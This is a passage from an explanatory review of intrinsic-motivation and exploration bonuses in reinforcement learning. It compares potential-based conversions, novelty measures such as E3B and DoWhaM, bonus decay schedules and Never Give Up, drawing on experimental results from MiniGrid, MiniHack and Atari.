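Repayment does not have to wait until the end. Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), from the same paper, uses a matching function m(t, i), which is the share of the bonus from step i that the agent repays at step t:

F′_t = F_t − Σ γ^{i−t} F_i m(t, i), summed over i from 0 to t

The function must satisfy two conditions. The shares for each bonus must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, so that the scheme subtracts exactly the amount the agent received. And m(t, i) must be zero when i is later than t, so that the scheme never subtracts a bonus before the agent receives it. Forbes and colleagues prove that every such scheme preserves the optimal policies, and that any potential-based reward with this property can be written as a GRM scheme.

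In their experiments they used a fixed delay of D steps, with anything still outstanding due at the last step.

| Scheme | Reward at an ordinary step | Reward at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain bonus | F_t | F_t |
| GRM, D = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GRM, D = 1 | F_t − F_{t−1}/γ | −F_{t−1}/γ |
| GRM, D = 10 | F_t − F_{t−10}/γ¹⁰ | Minus the previous ten bonuses, with interest |
| PBIM | F_t | Minus all earlier bonuses, with interest |

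With D = 0 the bonus disappears, which removes the distraction but also any help with exploration. With D = 1, an agent that repeatedly drops and picks up the key for a steady bonus of b gets b − b/0.99 per step, a loss of about 1% of b. Moving from a familiar state to an unfamiliar one still earns an immediate gain.

### In DoorKey, the plain bonus led to dawdling

Forbes and colleagues tested eight schemes on the 8 × 8 DoorKey task. The reward for reaching the goal was 1 whenever the agent got there, so only discounting penalised delay. The bonus was β/n, where n counted the agent's visits, within the episode, to each combination of position and whether it held the key. The count ignored where a dropped key lay, which removed the most rewarding way to keep collecting bonuses in the 12-cell room. An agent could still "procrastinate", as they put it, by turning on the spot or using the toggle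 action on empty space.

Their inequality for when procrastination is worthwhile implies that an agent one step from the goal gains by waiting another step as long as n, the tile's count after the wait, is below β/(1 − γ). The wait reduces the discounted goal reward by 1 − γ and adds a bonus of β/n. At β = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, this threshold on n is 0.5, so waiting never helps. At γ = 0.995, the threshold is 4 for β = 0.02 and 5 for β = 0.025, so an agent can gain by waiting a few steps on each tile.

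The agents trained with PPO for 10 million steps and had a recurrent layer to give them some memory. The first three numeric columns show the average episode length at the end of training. Shorter is better, and values near the 640-step limit mean failure.

| Added reward | β = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | β = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | β = 0.025, γ = 0.995 | Steps to converge, β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 634.8 | 634.8 | Never |
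| Plain bonus | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 | 6.07 million |
| PBIM | 37.1 | 635.9 | 634.7 | Never |
| PBIM, normalised | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 1.26 million |
| GRM, D = 10 | 37.4 | 37.6 | 37.6 | 1.18 million |
| GRM, D = 10, normalised | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.0 | 1.19 million |
| GRM, D = 1 | 36.2 | 634.5 | 35.7 | 5.86 million |
| GRM, D = 1, normalised | 36.9 | 36.3 | 37.5 | 1.67 million |

The plain bonus had the effect the inequality predicts. Where waiting is never worthwhile, the agent took about one extra step per episode. Where waiting is worthwhile, it took around 25 more steps than the GRM agents with D = 10. Though slower, it still solved the task, which the agent without a bonus failed to do at γ = 0.995.

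The best evidence for this view comes from GRM with a delay of 10, which kept the benefit of the bonus and removed the dawdling in both harder settings, with or without normalisation.

The other rows are harder to reconcile with the theorem. All six converted bonuses have the same optimal policies, yet normalised PBIM settled at about 51 steps, and unnormalised PBIM failed twice. Unnormalised GRM with D = 1 failed at β = 0.02 but had the shortest episodes of all at β = 0.025. Forbes and colleagues suggest that the larger coefficient gave a stronger signal. The difference could also be due to chance, because they report the spread across 16 parallel copies of the environment, not across repeated training runs.

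### On the cliff, conversion removed a distraction

Cliff Walking is a small grid in which the agent starts at the bottom left and must reach the bottom right, with a cliff on the tiles between them. Falling off gives a reward of -100 and ends the episode, reaching the goal gives +100, and every other move gives -1. The best route takes 13 moves, for a total reward of 88. The agents used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each position, and their bonus came from RND.

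Forbes and colleagues chose this task because it needs no bonus, which let them test whether conversion would stop an unhelpful bonus from interfering. To keep the bonus from fading, they made the RND network learn very slowly and multiplied its output by 1,000. Nothing in this grid is random, so although they call the outcome a textbook noisy TV, the experiment tests a bonus that stays large after it has stopped being useful.

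Across ten runs per scheme, Q-learning without a bonus found the best route after about 500 episodes. With plain RND, the agent needed about 4,000 episodes to get similar rewards, and it settled on a longer route. The normalised versions of PBIM and GRM learned about as fast as the agent with no bonus. In a final test without random actions, only the agents trained with no bonus or with either version of GRM with D = 1 consistently took the 13-move route.

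An earlier paper from the group, *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), reports a starker contrast. Agents with plain RND or unnormalised PBIM never reached the goal, while normalised PBIM matched the agent with no bonus. The share of random actions took 2,250 episodes to fall to 10% in that experiment, compared with 180 in the later one, which may explain why the same bonus prevented success in the earlier experiment but only delayed it in the later one.

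Both papers also used a grid 50 tiles long, where random moves rarely reach the goal and a bonus ought to help. In the earlier paper, no agent learned a stable route in 10,000 episodes, though agents with normalised PBIM earned significantly more than those without a bonus. The later paper reports the same settings, but every agent, including the one without a bonus, finished within about one step of the best. The cliff tests therefore support PBIM as protection against distraction but give little evidence that it speeds up learning.

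### Invariance describes optimal policies, not the learner

Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES), also by Behboudian and colleagues, gives the same guarantee without later taking back the added reward. It lowers the coefficient on that reward to zero during training, so the agent finishes training on the task reward alone. Forbes and colleagues object that this works by removing the added reward from part of the training. The designer still has to weigh its benefits against its harms when deciding how long to keep it.

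The methods Forbes and colleagues propose make a different compromise, which is to rely on the agent learning imperfectly. Under PBIM, a deduction at the end of each episode cancels the earlier bonuses, so the total is always zero after discounting. An agent that accounted for this perfectly would have no reason to explore, since every policy would look equally good before its first success. PBIM helps only because a real agent is slow to connect the deduction with the bonuses that caused it. Forbes and colleagues say they put the deduction late to make this connection hard to learn.

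They also concede that an agent can learn it too early. In the easiest DoorKey setting, normalised PBIM took 1.67 million steps to converge, compared with 1.46 million for the plain bonus. They suggest that the agent had learned to ignore the bonus before it had fully solved the task. A very short delay makes this more likely, and a very long one can leave the agent chasing bonuses for most of its training. (The same group later developed another conversion, ADOPS, for the long episodes of Montezuma's Revenge.)

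Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for ordinary potentials, a learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potentials as its initial value estimates. The shaping therefore acts as a first guess at the values and has little effect in the long run. Learning is easy if the guess is close to the true values, but Parr warns that a terrible guess can slow learning and waste exploration, even though the optimal policy remains the same.

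The theorem identifies which policies are optimal but doesn't guarantee that a learner will reach one. Whether PPO does depends on the algorithm, the network and the length of training. Forbes and colleagues expect an agent to unlearn the false associations created by subtracting the bonus later, if it has enough time. At γ = 0.995, 10 million steps were not enough for the agent with unnormalised PBIM, which still ran out of time in almost every episode.

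## The view that novelty works once it is measured properly

PBIM and GRM give an agent a bonus for dropping the key in a new cell and later take it back. Other researchers would rather not give that bonus at all. They think novelty is a good guide to useful exploration, and that agents get distracted because the usual formulas count the wrong things as new.

The best evidence for trusting novelty comes from agents trained without any task reward. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained such agents in 54 environments, most of them Atari games. Their only reward was a network's error in predicting features of the next observation, so they looked for observations the network predicted badly. One version scored more game points than a random agent in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the pattern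 of bricks gets more complicated the longer the ball stays in play, so the agent learned to keep it in play. Burda and colleagues suggest that novelty is correlated with the score because designers build games to lead players onwards.

Some of the exceptions resemble the example of the key and the door. In Pong, the agent's games got longer while its score stopped improving, because it was maximising the number of bounces. When curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles, the rallies lasted so long that the Atari emulator stopped responding and began cycling through random background colours.

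### A television with a remote control

A bonus based on prediction error has the weakness that it keeps rewarding random outcomes, however long the network trains. Suppose the bonus is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to what happened. If the outcome is random, even a perfect network leaves an average bonus equal to the entropy of the outcome. A button that brings up one of 32 equally likely channels would then give the agent a bonus of log 32, or about 3.5, at every press, forever.

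Burda and colleagues saw no sign of this problem in their games, so they built a test for it. The agent started in a 3D maze of nine rooms and got a reward of 1 for reaching the farthest room. It could move forward, look left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. With the task reward alone, PPO never found the goal. With a curiosity bonus, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent another action, which changed the television to a random channel.

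Learning slowed down drastically, but when the runs went on for long enough, the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently. This result was weaker than the irresistible attraction predicted in the thought experiment behind the test. Because the agent can use the remote control to produce a surprise at any time, a filter that removes events outside the agent's control will not remove these surprises.

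RND's fixed prediction target avoids part of this problem, but its agents were still distracted in another way. The RND paper reports that once agents in Montezuma's Revenge had collected every reward they could reliably get, they jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and hopped on and off disappearing platforms. The paper calls this "dancing with skulls" and tentatively attributes it to dangerous moments being hard to reach and therefore staying rare in the agent's experience. If so, the bonus measured rarity correctly, but rarity was a poor guide to what the agent should do next.

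### Features limited to what the agent controls

ICM's features φ, from which a network can guess the agent's action, were an early repair. ICM learns them by minimising

−log p(a | φ(s), φ(s′))

where a is the action between states s and s′. Clouds drifting past a window carry no information about the agent's action, so the features can leave them out, and the agent then earns nothing for watching clouds.

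This filter does not remove the television with a remote control. The network has to detect that the picture changed to infer that the agent pressed the button, so the features keep some information about the picture, and the next picture is still unpredictable. In the maze, the television slowed down agents with these features as well as agents with random ones. The filter also does not remove the key in DoorKey, which moves only when the agent moves it.

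Filtering can also remove too much. Burda and colleagues wanted features that are compact, keep all the important information and stay stable during training, but judged that none of the four kinds they compared was sure to do all three. Features learned by guessing actions may miss anything the agent cannot immediately affect, such as a gate that opens on a timer.

### RIDE and NovelD depend on an episodic count

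RIDE keeps ICM's way of learning features but drops prediction error as the reward. It divides its reward for changing the features by the square root of an episodic count N_e:

r = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √N_e(s′)

The agent no longer earns a bonus for prediction errors, so even a random event earns nothing if the features ignore it. Moving objects is still rewarded, and the formula has no lifetime term. If dropping or picking up the key moves the features by a distance D, an agent that alternates between the two for all 640 steps of a DoorKey episode earns about 68.7D, which is D times the total from the plain count bonus.

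NovelD, from 2021, aims to reward the agent for crossing the frontier between familiar and unfamiliar territory. With b(s) for the RND error in state s, the bonus is

r = max(b(s′) − α·b(s), 0) if s′ is new in this episode, and 0 otherwise

This stops the agent from farming a small cycle but not from moving the key to new cells, although the bonus for moving the key shrinks over training as RND's network learns to predict the resulting views. How much more NovelD rewards entering unfamiliar territory than moving around inside it depends on α. Henaff and colleagues tried 0.1 and 0.5 in their 2022 experiments and settled on 0.1. At that value, moving between two equally unfamiliar states earns 90% of the bonus for entering the second from fully familiar ground.

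Henaff and colleagues also removed the episodic count from RIDE, NovelD and AGAC, a method that rewards an agent for behaving differently from a copy trained to imitate it, to test how much the new ideas contributed on their own. The agents then failed to learn, or learned much more slowly, on MiniGrid tasks that earlier papers had used. The count, which the designers had added as a heuristic, was therefore essential, but it stops working when no observation repeats.

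### E3B replaces the count with a measure of difference

Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses (E3B), the method Henaff and colleagues proposed instead, measures how much the current features differ from those earlier in the episode:

b(s_t) = φ(s_t)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(s_t), where C = Σ φ(s_i) φ(s_i)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the earlier steps i, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. The matrix C records which directions in feature space the agent has covered during the episode. The bonus is small along directions covered often and large along the rest. If every state had its own direction, the bonus would be roughly 1/N_e, so E3B extends counting to states that never repeat exactly.

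Henaff and colleagues set λ to 0.1. With feature vectors of length 1 and no further rescaling, the first visit to a state gives a bonus of 10, the second 0.91 and the third 0.48. An agent that alternated between two such states for 640 steps would collect about 32, with 20 of that from the first two steps, so it would gain little by repeating a small cycle. E3B learns its features by predicting actions, as ICM does, which also helps it filter out MiniHack's step counter.

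Actions that change the features without advancing the task remain rewarding, which is why E3B agents also collected useless MiniHack messages.

### The best thing to count depended on the task

The 2022 paper compared these bonuses on 16 MiniHack tasks, with five runs of 50 million steps for each. Nine tasks were mainly about navigation, and seven required the agent to pick up and use objects. Henaff and colleagues ran NovelD with different episodic counts and kept the rest of its formula the same.

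| Episodic bonus | Nine navigation tasks | Seven object tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Count of positions | Excellent | Failed on all |
| Count of text messages | Failed on most | Very good |
| Count of symbolic maps | Good on some | Poor |
| E3B (no count) | Good | Good |

A fourth count, over the full observation, failed on all but two of the 16 tasks because of the step counter.

One of the object tasks shows why counting messages worked there. The agent has to walk to a wand, pick it up and zap it, and each step brings up a new message, so the count rewards every step of the solution. Zapping doesn't change the agent's position, so counting positions doesn't help. Counting positions works better in rooms with lava walls and doors that are already open, because the only message the agent gets there is that it has bumped into a wall, while every new position may bring it nearer to the goal.

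E3B had the best overall score of the methods compared, using the same algorithm on every task. But its performance fell significantly when the researchers replaced its features with random ones or with features from the agent's own policy network. It also fell when they computed the bonus over all of training instead of one episode.

### When to reset the count also depends on the features

A year later, Henaff and colleagues explained why lifetime bonuses had succeeded in some of their experiments and episodic bonuses in others. For each set of features z, such as a position or a message, let V(z) be the value of the worst state the agent can reach that has those features. If V(z) is high, finding z is good whatever the state's other features are.

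A lifetime bonus works if V hardly changes between maps, as with messages about opening doors, because the features the agent finds valuable stay valuable. If V changes a lot, as it does for positions when the goal moves, an episodic bonus works better, provided the episode is long enough for the agent to cover all the features.

A designer who does not know which case applies can multiply the two bonuses. In the simplest version, the agent receives a bonus of 1/√N the first time it visits a state in an episode and nothing for later visits in that episode. N is the number of visits to that state over the agent's lifetime.

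| Task | What N counts | Lifetime | Episodic | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava rooms, new map every episode | Positions | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Corridors, one fixed map | Positions | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Locked room with a key, new map every episode | Messages | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Lava rooms, new map every episode | Messages | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.97 |

The product comes close to the better of the two in every row. In DoorKey, it would also restore the fading that a purely episodic count lacks.

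Henaff and colleagues then multiplied E3B by the lifetime bonus from RND or NovelD, which gave the best MiniHack results up to that time. Adding the bonuses instead brought no meaningful improvement. They suggest that the episodic part comes to dominate a sum as the lifetime part shrinks, whereas in a product the lifetime part has an effect at any size. On photorealistic images of houses, the product beat the lifetime bonuses but not E3B alone.

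### DoWhaM rewards actions that seldom have an effect

In 2021, Seurin, Strub and colleagues, in *Don’t Do What Doesn’t Matter*, shifted attention from states to actions. Turning nearly always changes something, whereas "pick up" does nothing unless there is an object in front of the agent. Their method, DoWhaM, keeps two lifetime counts for each action a: U(a), the number of times the agent has tried it, and E(a), the number of times it changed the state. From these it computes

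B(a) = (η^(1 − E(a)/U(a)) − 1) / (η − 1)

The agent receives a bonus of B(a)/√N_e(s′) if its action changes the state and no bonus otherwise. The constant η sets how strongly the bonus favours actions that rarely change the state. For example, with η = 40, B is 0.68 for an action that changes the state one time in ten, 0.14 for one that does so half the time, and 0.01 for one that does so nine times in ten.

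Turning left and right on the spot therefore earns almost nothing. Dropping the key earns a lot at first because "drop" works only when the agent is holding something. But an agent that farms this bonus by pressing "drop" only with the key in hand succeeds nearly every time, which raises E/U and lowers B. B may fall slowly because the counts also include the failed attempts from earlier in training.

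Seurin and colleagues trained agents without task reward in a MiniGrid task where the agent has to find a key, unlock a room and pick up a ball. After 10 million steps, the DoWhaM agent completed this sequence 7% of the time, while agents with a count bonus, RND or RIDE each did so less than 0.6% of the time. These three also used "pick up", "drop" and "toggle", but mostly where the actions had no effect. With the task reward switched on, DoWhaM solved all eight MiniGrid tasks in the comparison.

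The researchers also looked for the behaviour their bonus seemed likely to cause. In what they call the ball pit problem, an agent stays in a room full of objects because there is so much to pick up. Every method got worse as they scattered more objects through a series of rooms, but only DoWhaM still reached the exit consistently in the version with the most objects.

DoWhaM is still vulnerable to the noisy TV, as Seurin and colleagues acknowledge, because it counts any change in the observation as an effect. Judging by the formula, an agent could earn a large bonus for a useless action in front of the screen. If the television is visible from only a few places, pressing "drop" with empty hands appears to have an effect only there, so B stays high, and each new picture counts as a first visit.

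### Rewarding progress in learning

All the bonuses so far reward the agent for something about the state it reaches or the change it causes. A different line of work, going back to Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991, rewards improvement in the agent's predictions. In its simplest form,

bonus = earlier prediction error − current prediction error

On television static the error stays high, so the difference is about zero. The difference is also about zero for a key drop that the network has already learned. It stays positive only for something the network is still learning.

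The difference between a network's earlier and current error is hard to estimate because errors vary a lot from one observation to the next. Learning Progress Monitoring, a method from 2025, uses a second network that learns to predict how large the first network's error was before its latest round of training. The bonus is this predicted earlier error minus the first network's current error. The second network also learns the typical error on static, so the bonus for static averages zero.

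Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Measuring Learning Progress via Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, avoid comparing errors at all and look at the changes inside the prediction network. Their bonus for an observation is

r = (1/√d) Σ |g_i · m_i / s_i|

summed over the network's d parameters. Here g_i is the gradient, the direction and strength with which this observation would push parameter i, and m_i is the momentum, a running average of earlier pushes. The divisor s_i, based on the average squared push, puts all parameters on a similar scale. Static pushes a parameter up one moment and down the next, so its contributions to the momentum largely cancel. A regular pattern keeps pushing the same way.

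Blad and colleagues first tested gradient-momentum coupling (GMC) on a problem without movement, in which an agent chose the group of images on which a classifier would train next. In some groups, the labels kept changing at random. An agent rewarded for prediction error kept choosing the noisiest group, and the classifier's loss over all of training was 13% higher than with random choices on one set of images and 23% higher on the other. With GMC, the loss was within 1% of random choice. When every label was learnable, prediction error did slightly better than GMC. GMC stopped the agent from favoring noisy images, but in these tests it was hardly better than choosing at random.

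An earlier version of the paper used the 8 × 8 DoorKey task, with random numbers filling the observation whenever the agent stood on or next to the door. By the end of training, ICM had the lowest average reward, below PPO with no bonus. Replacing ICM's prediction error with GMC gave the highest average reward. This ranking is only tentative because the confidence intervals overlapped heavily, even with 20 runs per method. Without the noise, PPO with no bonus ranked first.

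The current version moves to MiniGrid's MultiRoom tasks, with two to six rooms and 50 runs per method. The researchers added no noise, but turning on the spot acted like a television for ICM's agents. An agent with a partial view cannot predict what it will see when it turns, so turning keeps producing prediction error. Turning accounted for a larger share of the bonus under ICM than under ICM with GMC, throughout training and in all four tasks. The gap was widest with six rooms, where the ICM agent spent the great majority of its steps turning. Blad and colleagues say this is why ICM's advantage declined in the larger tasks.

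As Blad and colleagues concede, GMC measures whether an observation affects parameters that are still changing, but not whether the changes are beneficial. An agent could therefore keep earning the GMC bonus for as long as its network was still learning from a complicated toy that was irrelevant to its task.

### Noise that the agent's own actions trigger

Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, short for conditional information gain, tested several of these bonuses against a harder version of the noisy TV. Their agents learn a model of the world and plan about 15 steps ahead inside it. The bonus depends on five networks that each predict the next state. For step t of a plan it is

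r_t = log(K_tt + ρ − kᵀ K̃⁻¹ k)

K_tt measures how much the five networks disagree about the step, and ρ is an allowance for noise. The last term subtracts the disagreement that earlier steps of the plan already account for. In that term, k compares this step's disagreement with that of the earlier steps, and K̃ compares the earlier steps' disagreements with one another. Suppose K_tt = 1, ρ = 0.1, and the second step produces exactly the same disagreement as the first. The number inside the logarithm then falls from 1.1 to 0.19, so planning to visit a place where the networks disagree twice is worth little more than planning to visit it once.

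The disagreement bonus for static disappears after enough training, because all five networks come to predict roughly the same average picture. Their predictions are still wrong, so a bonus based on prediction error would remain.

Joseph and colleagues trained agents without task reward on three MiniGrid tasks and counted how often they happened to succeed. They then added a distractor whose random output depended on the agent's actions. Agents with RND, ICM or E3B dropped to nearly zero successes on all three tasks. RND rewards any unfamiliar observation, and ICM's filter removes only noise that the agent's actions do not influence. Agents with CIG kept succeeding throughout training. Agents with Plan2Explore, an older method that rewards disagreement alone, also kept succeeding, but less often.

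In the same experiments, E3B had the lowest overall score of the seven methods across 12 tasks, including robot control. Multiplying its bonus by Plan2Explore's lifetime bonus gave a lower score than Plan2Explore alone. The comparison is not quite fair to E3B, because a 15-step imagined plan gives an episodic bonus very little history to work with, as Joseph and colleagues point out.

CIG had the highest overall score but was not the best in every test. In a maze with keys hidden in boxes and no distractor, agents with APT, which rewards spreading out over as many states as possible, succeeded about twice as often as agents with CIG. In a puzzle where each button also flips its neighbours, the two discovered a similar number of configurations, but the APT agent pressed buttons about ten times as often. The extra presses did no harm in this test, which had no task reward, and the experiments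 do not measure how either bonus would compete with a task reward.

### Choosing the features brings in knowledge of the task

The main objection to this programme is that a designer has to know the task to know which novelty matters. Henaff and colleagues make this point themselves about counts. A designer who picks the right count has already supplied part of the solution, because counting positions amounts to telling the agent that the task is about going places, and counting messages amounts to telling it that the task is about using things.

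Supporters can answer that the later methods rely on much weaker assumptions. The principles of attending to what the agent can control and preferring what it can still learn apply to a great many tasks, and E3B, GMC and CIG need no list of important objects. On this view, such a bonus succeeds if it gets the agent to its first task reward sooner on most of the tasks people care about.

The experiments support this answer only in part. E3B scored well on the seven object tasks only after Henaff and colleagues removed the useless actions. With the full set, neither E3B nor any competing method solved these tasks. Removing those actions built knowledge of the task into the action set, though the algorithm itself contained none. DoWhaM's assumption that rarely effective actions are important also suits MiniGrid unusually well, since so many MiniGrid tasks depend on keys, boxes and doors.

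Better measurement also cannot make a bonus depend on the task if the bonus is calculated only from the agent's observations and actions, as every bonus in this section is. Two versions of DoorKey could have the same rooms, objects and observations but different task rewards, one for reaching the square behind the locked door and the other for standing in a particular corner of the first room. The agent would get the same bonus for handling the key in both versions, which would lead it towards the goal in the first and waste its time in the second. Some researchers now ask a language model which events are interesting, which adds knowledge of the task from outside the agent's own experience.

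## The view that the bonus should fade or be kept apart from the task policy

A bonus that rewards pointless key drops may do no lasting harm. The designer cares about how the trained agent behaves, and needs the bonus only to bring the agent to places where it can learn the task. On this view, the agent can seek novelty while it gathers experience, provided that the task reward alone determines its final behavior. The designer can leave the bonus formula biased and instead limit how long the bonus lasts or which policy it trains.

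### Bonuses that help in one game and hurt in another

Much of the motivation came from a comparison on Atari games. Earlier researchers had mostly tuned their bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, using different learning algorithms and amounts of training, so nobody could tell how much the bonuses themselves contributed. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) gave every agent the same algorithm, Rainbow, which combines several improvements to the way neural networks learn action values. They trained agents on 60 games for 200 million frames each, with five runs per method. A quarter of the time, the emulator repeated the agent's previous action instead of the one it had just chosen, which makes it hard to succeed with a memorised sequence.

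The baseline was ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action it rates highest and occasionally takes a random one (1% of the time after the first million frames). Other agents also received a bonus from RND, ICM or pseudo-counts. These are some of the final scores:

| Game | ε-greedy only | RND | Pseudo-counts | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 2,796 |
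| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,333 |
| Chopper Command | 12,578 | 2,675 | 12,133 | 11,595 |
| Seaquest | 16,045 | 11,821 | 27,028 | 15,470 |
| Space Invaders | 4,172 | 3,232 | 2,229 | 4,936 |
| Enduro | 2,153 | 2,176 | 2,185 | 32 |

The bonuses greatly improved results on Montezuma's Revenge. They gave no visible advantage on the six other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore, including Gravitar. Across all 60 games, RND's final score was higher than the baseline's in 25, equal in one and lower in 34, though many of the gaps are tiny.

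Enduro, a racing game, is the oddest case. The ICM agents averaged 1,727 points after 10 million frames, slightly more than the baseline, but their average fell to 238 after 100 million frames and to 32 by the end. Taïga and colleagues did not investigate why, so the cause could be unstable learning rather than distraction. Either way, the agents learned to play well and then lost the ability while still training on the bonus.

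Taïga and colleagues had tuned each bonus coefficient β on Montezuma's Revenge, which might have made the agents explore too much in other games. They therefore retuned β for RND and one pseudo-count bonus on five other games. The best value for pseudo-counts fell from 0.0005 to 0.0001, while RND's stayed at 0.00005. Neither method performed better on easy games outside the five.

They also offer an explanation that doesn't involve distraction. Rainbow replays experiences more often when its predictions about them were badly wrong, so it can learn from a rare reward without a bonus to draw the agent back to it. The comparison is strong evidence that any bonus with a fixed β is unsafe as a default, but weaker evidence about what goes wrong.

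### Lowering β as training goes on

The simplest remedy is to start with a useful β and shrink it. Andres, Villar-Rodriguez and Del Ser (2022), in *An Evaluation Study of Intrinsic Motivation Techniques applied to Reinforcement Learning*, tried two ways of doing this on MiniGrid tasks. One follows a fixed curve,

β_t = A + (K − A) / (1 + exp(−16B(1 − t/F)))^20

where K is the starting value, A the final value (for example K/100), F the planned number of training steps and B the steepness of the curve. At their setting of B = 0.5, β is still 70% of K halfway through training but only 9% after three quarters. In the DoorKey example, a β that started at 0.05 would fall below 0.0098, the discounted break-even for endless rearranging, about 70% of the way through.

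The other schedule adapts to the agent's income from bonuses. If G is the total bonus in the latest batch of experience and H is the average over all batches so far, then

β = K · min(G/H, 1)

An agent that collects half its usual bonus therefore has its coefficient halved as well.

Both schedules helped in some rooms. In KeyCorridor, another task with a key and a locked door, a lifetime count bonus with a fixed β did not solve the task within 30 million steps. The fixed curve solved it in 22.9 million, but the adaptive rule did not. With RND, the adaptive rule cut the time from 10.8 to 6.0 million steps. With RIDE in a chain of seven large rooms, it turned a task that took 4.0 million steps into one the agent never solved. Andres and colleagues suspect that very large early bonuses had inflated H, which pushed β down too soon. When they averaged over only the last 1,000 batches, the agent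 solved the task in 3.9 million steps. (All these results come from three runs per setting.)

Changing the measure of novelty had a much larger effect than any schedule. When Andres and colleagues kept β fixed and divided the lifetime count bonus by an episodic count term, the agent solved KeyCorridor in 4.0 million steps. This supports the view that the bonus needs a better measure of novelty, at least in MiniGrid.

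More fundamentally, a schedule has to reflect when exploration is finished. The fixed curve uses the length of training as a proxy, so if the designer guesses F badly, the bonus disappears too early or interferes for too long. The adaptive rule relies on a fall in the bonus the agent collects. But an agent that repeatedly exploits an episodic count can collect the same amount in every episode, so G/H stays near 1 and β never drops. The amount collected can also fall before the agent has found the goal. When Taïga and colleagues extended training to a billion frames, scores on most of the hard games levelled off or declined, and they suggest that the bonus may have collapsed while the agents still needed it.

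### One policy explores and another performs

Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, object to searching for the right coefficient and decay rate at all. Such a search is itself a kind of exploration, they argue, because the designer tries many settings and keeps the one that happens to steer the agent to the solution. They prefer to train two policies:

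- The exploring policy acts in the environment and learns from the combined reward.
- The task policy learns from the same experience, but with the bonus removed.

If the explorer finishes DoorKey after 600 steps of moving the key around, the designer can ignore those steps, because the task policy can learn from the same episode that reaching the goal square gives a reward, and work out a shorter route to it.

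The difficulty is that the task policy has to learn from behaviour that is not its own. One correction, importance sampling, multiplies each update by

ρ = π_task(a | s) / π_explore(a | s)

the ratio of the probabilities that the two policies give to the action. Suppose the task policy would walk through the open door 90% of the time and the explorer does so 1% of the time. Each such step then gets a weight of 90, and a handful of lucky steps dominates the learning. If the explorer never walks through the door, there is nothing to reweight.

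In tests on two small environments, the task policies were less sensitive to β and to the speed of decay than agents trained on the combined reward, and some needed up to about 40% fewer steps. Their results still varied a lot between runs in several tasks. Schäfer and colleagues attribute this to the growing difference between the two policies, and found that penalising the difference made learning steadier.

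That penalty can also hurt performance. A later Atari comparison, by the group that developed the constrained method described below, included a version of this approach that kept the explorer close to the task policy. It scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, where plain RND scored 2,280. A likely reason is that before the agent has found any reward, the task policy has learned nothing useful, so the penalty restricts the explorer when exploration matters most.

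### Never Give Up trains 32 policies at once

*Never Give Up*, the DeepMind paper by Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, rejects fading altogether. If the bonus for a place disappears, the agent has no reason to return to it, even if something valuable lies just beyond. The paper therefore multiplies an episodic bonus, similar to 1/√N, by a lifetime novelty factor that can range only from 1 to 5. As a place becomes familiar over the agent's lifetime, the factor can fall to 1, which leaves the episodic bonus intact.

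Since such a bonus would influence behaviour forever, the agent learns 32 policies, each with a different bonus coefficient β_i. A single network estimates Q(x, a, β_i), the value of action a in situation x when the bonus coefficient is β_i. The coefficients run from β_0 = 0 to β_31 = 0.3, and those in between follow an S-shaped curve that puts most of them near either end. Parallel copies of the agent gather experience with different coefficients. The researchers set β to 0 to measure performance.

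The next table compares this agent with two others built on the same base, one with no bonus and one with a single policy at β = 0.3.

| Game | No bonus | One policy, β = 0.3 | 32 policies, tested at β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | −9.4 | 19.6 |
| Breakout | 838 | 864 | 533 |
| Beam Rider | 111,100 | 114,600 | 68,700 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,300 | 8,700 | 10,400 |
| Private Eye | 32,500 | 60,600 | 100,000 |
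| Pitfall! | −3.5 | 9,400 | 8,400 |

Separation helped most clearly on Pong, where the single exploring policy lost most points but the family contained a policy that won nearly all of them. It also helped on Private Eye, where the family explored further than the agent with no bonus and made better use of what it found.

But the family did worse than either alternative on Breakout and Beam Rider. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues think what the shared network learned for the bonus interfered with the task policy. Over all 57 Atari games they tested, the median score was about 1,350% of a human player's, compared with 1,452% for the same base agent without a bonus. Each agent trained for 35 billion frames, 175 times as many as in the comparison by Taïga and colleagues.

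On Montezuma's Revenge, the policy with β = 0.3 scored more points than the one with β = 0, so removing the bonus at the end lowered the agent's score. Reaching the second level takes a long series of moves that earn no points at the time, some of which cannot be undone, and the task policy had not learned to connect those moves with the points that follow.

A further experiment suggests that the bonus does more than guide data collection. In the standard version, each policy learned only from experience gathered with its own coefficient. When the policies also learned from one another's experience, average performance on the hard games fell slightly. The task policy seems to have gained mainly from what the shared network learned about the game while the exploratory policies were trained, such as how to recognise objects and positions, and much less from the data those policies collected.

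### EIPO sets the balance by comparing two policies

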